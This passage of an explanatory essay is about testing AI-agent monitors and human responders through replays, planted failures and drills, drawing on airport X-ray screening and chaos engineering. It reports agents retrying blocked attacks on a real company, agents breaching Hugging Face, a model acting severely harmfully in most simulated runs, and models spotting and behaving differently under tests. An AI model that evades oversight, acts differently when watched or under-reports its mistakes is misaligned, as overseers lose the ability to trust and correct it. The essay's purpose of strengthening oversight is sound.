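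A recording can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked, so Anthropic restarted the models from the point of the block in a small number of trials. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

If only failures are replayed, a monitor that flags everything will also score well. Anthropic's classifiers against cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would presumably have blocked honest attempts at the same exercise too, and Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests because they flag so much. A fair test also replays runs of the same kind that had no failures and reports the false alarms.

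OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The agents reached the internet 76.5 hours before that breach, so detection would have taken less than about 53 hours instead of 276. If staff had then taken the full 30 minutes that OpenAI's new rules allow before a pause, the pause would still have come more than 23 hours before the breach.

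But the replay tested only the software. A drill could show whether staff would now stop a run like the one they let continue on 27 June.

Testing a monitor on an incident that engineers knew about when they built it makes the monitor look better than it is, because they knew what to look for. Wu's figures show how large this effect can be, with all six known failures caught but none of the four new ones. The auto-mode result is more informative than the success of Anthropic's new monitors, because nobody had designed auto mode for these incidents. An operator can get similar evidence about a new monitor by leaving it unchanged and testing it on incidents that come to light later.

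### Fake guns in real luggage

For years, airports have planted failures for staff to catch while they work. Security officers check X-ray images of thousands of harmless bags and almost never see a weapon, and people miss targets more often when they are rare. In one simulated baggage task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that held a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

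Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. The officer is supposed to report it, and the system records the response. Many countries require the method. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that officers at one European airport caught 88 percent of the planted images, in line with the 80 to 90 percent reported in earlier studies. These figures probably overstate the officers' skill. When 51 of them rated 600 of the images, they judged 34 percent unrealistic, for example because a gun lay in plain view on top of a purse or a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged only 8 percent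 of the images unrealistic when the object was inside a bag, compared with 65 percent when it lay among loose items in a tray.

The scores are still useful for comparing officers, since those who catch more planted images also do better on a separate certification test. They are much less reliable for estimating how many real weapons get through.

It is less clear that planting targets makes people more attentive. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* tested seven ways to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing slower answers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no better than having two people screen each case. An operator should therefore use planted failures mainly as a measurement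 and not rely on them to improve alertness.

The method suits people who review alerts or approve an agent's actions. Anthropic used a version of it when it slipped a dangerous command into programmers' permission requests. A company whose reviewers see 509 alerts a day could plant two more each day, adding about ten minutes of work, and have 60 results after a month. It would have to exclude the planted alerts from its precision figures and tell reviewers soon afterwards whether they had caught them.

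Even a test as simple as threat image projection needs maintenance. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that nearly 14 percent of American airports had submitted no results from it in 2013, and that nobody at headquarters checked which airports were missing. Staff had also switched it off for long periods on some new X-ray machines that didn't work with its software.

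### Drills in software operations

Software companies are used to breaking their own systems on purpose, a practice engineers call chaos engineering. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random, so engineers have to design services that survive the loss. Google runs large disaster exercises that also test whether staff can reach one another and make decisions when their usual tools are down.

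Chaos Monkey normally runs during office hours, when people are available to repair any real damage. Teams testing agents could sensibly start the same way, with an announced drill at eleven in the morning. They could then fix the obvious faults and move on to unannounced drills at night once the basic chain works. Only the later drills should count towards the 59.

OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its security controls work, along with decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. These can run far more often than drills with people. But a company that relied on them alone could have a perfect detector and not notice that an engineer dismisses its alerts.

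### When staff recognise the drill

People respond faster when they know that someone is timing them. The US airport security agency, TSA, tested its officers by having local staff send people through checkpoints with forbidden objects. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, and officers did worse than the local results had suggested. TSA's early findings suggested that the local tests had not been kept secret. According to GAO, officials at seven of ten airports had trouble finding testers the officers wouldn't recognise. The gap between the local and contractor results later narrowed, which TSA attributed to better communication with the managers responsible.

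Engineers at the refund shop could just as easily recognize a drill if every drill used the same five customer accounts or took place on a Tuesday. The shop should vary the accounts, the kind of failure and the tester. After each drill, the tester can ask the engineer whether she guessed it was a drill, and when. If engineers take six minutes when they have guessed and 14 when they haven't, the shop should plan for 14.

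It would be worse for an engineer to mistake a real failure for a drill. Staff should treat every alert as real until the agent has stopped, and only then find out whether it was a drill. That rule also removes any reason to spend time guessing.

### When the agent suspects a test

AI models can often recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would correctly pick out the test about 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The models were asked directly, so the result doesn't show how often an agent considers whether it is being tested while it works.

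It is also unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of a test changed how safely it acted, and another experiment that found small effects at most. This uncertainty already has practical consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a model an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

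A test can mislead in either direction, because an agent may behave better if it thinks someone is watching or worse if it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models did so in about a third, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real work.

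For most drills, the operator can avoid the problem by planting the fault in the agent's surroundings. The retailer could add a row to a file of dummy customers, which would cause the agent to write wrong addresses without deciding to misbehave. The operator could also replay a recorded failure through the live monitor and paging system, with no agent involved. The planted data still has to look ordinary, because the monitor is often a language model too and may dismiss a refund to "Test Customer 1" as harmless, much as Anthropic's offline monitor accepted that the internet was a simulation.

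Testing whether the agent will report its own mistakes is harder, because an agent that suspects a drill may report them more readily than it would in normal operation. The operator can check for this by auditing a random sample of real runs to see what share of the mistakes the agent reported. If the agent reported 90 percent of planted mistakes but only 50 percent of those found in the audit, the operator should plan with the lower figure.
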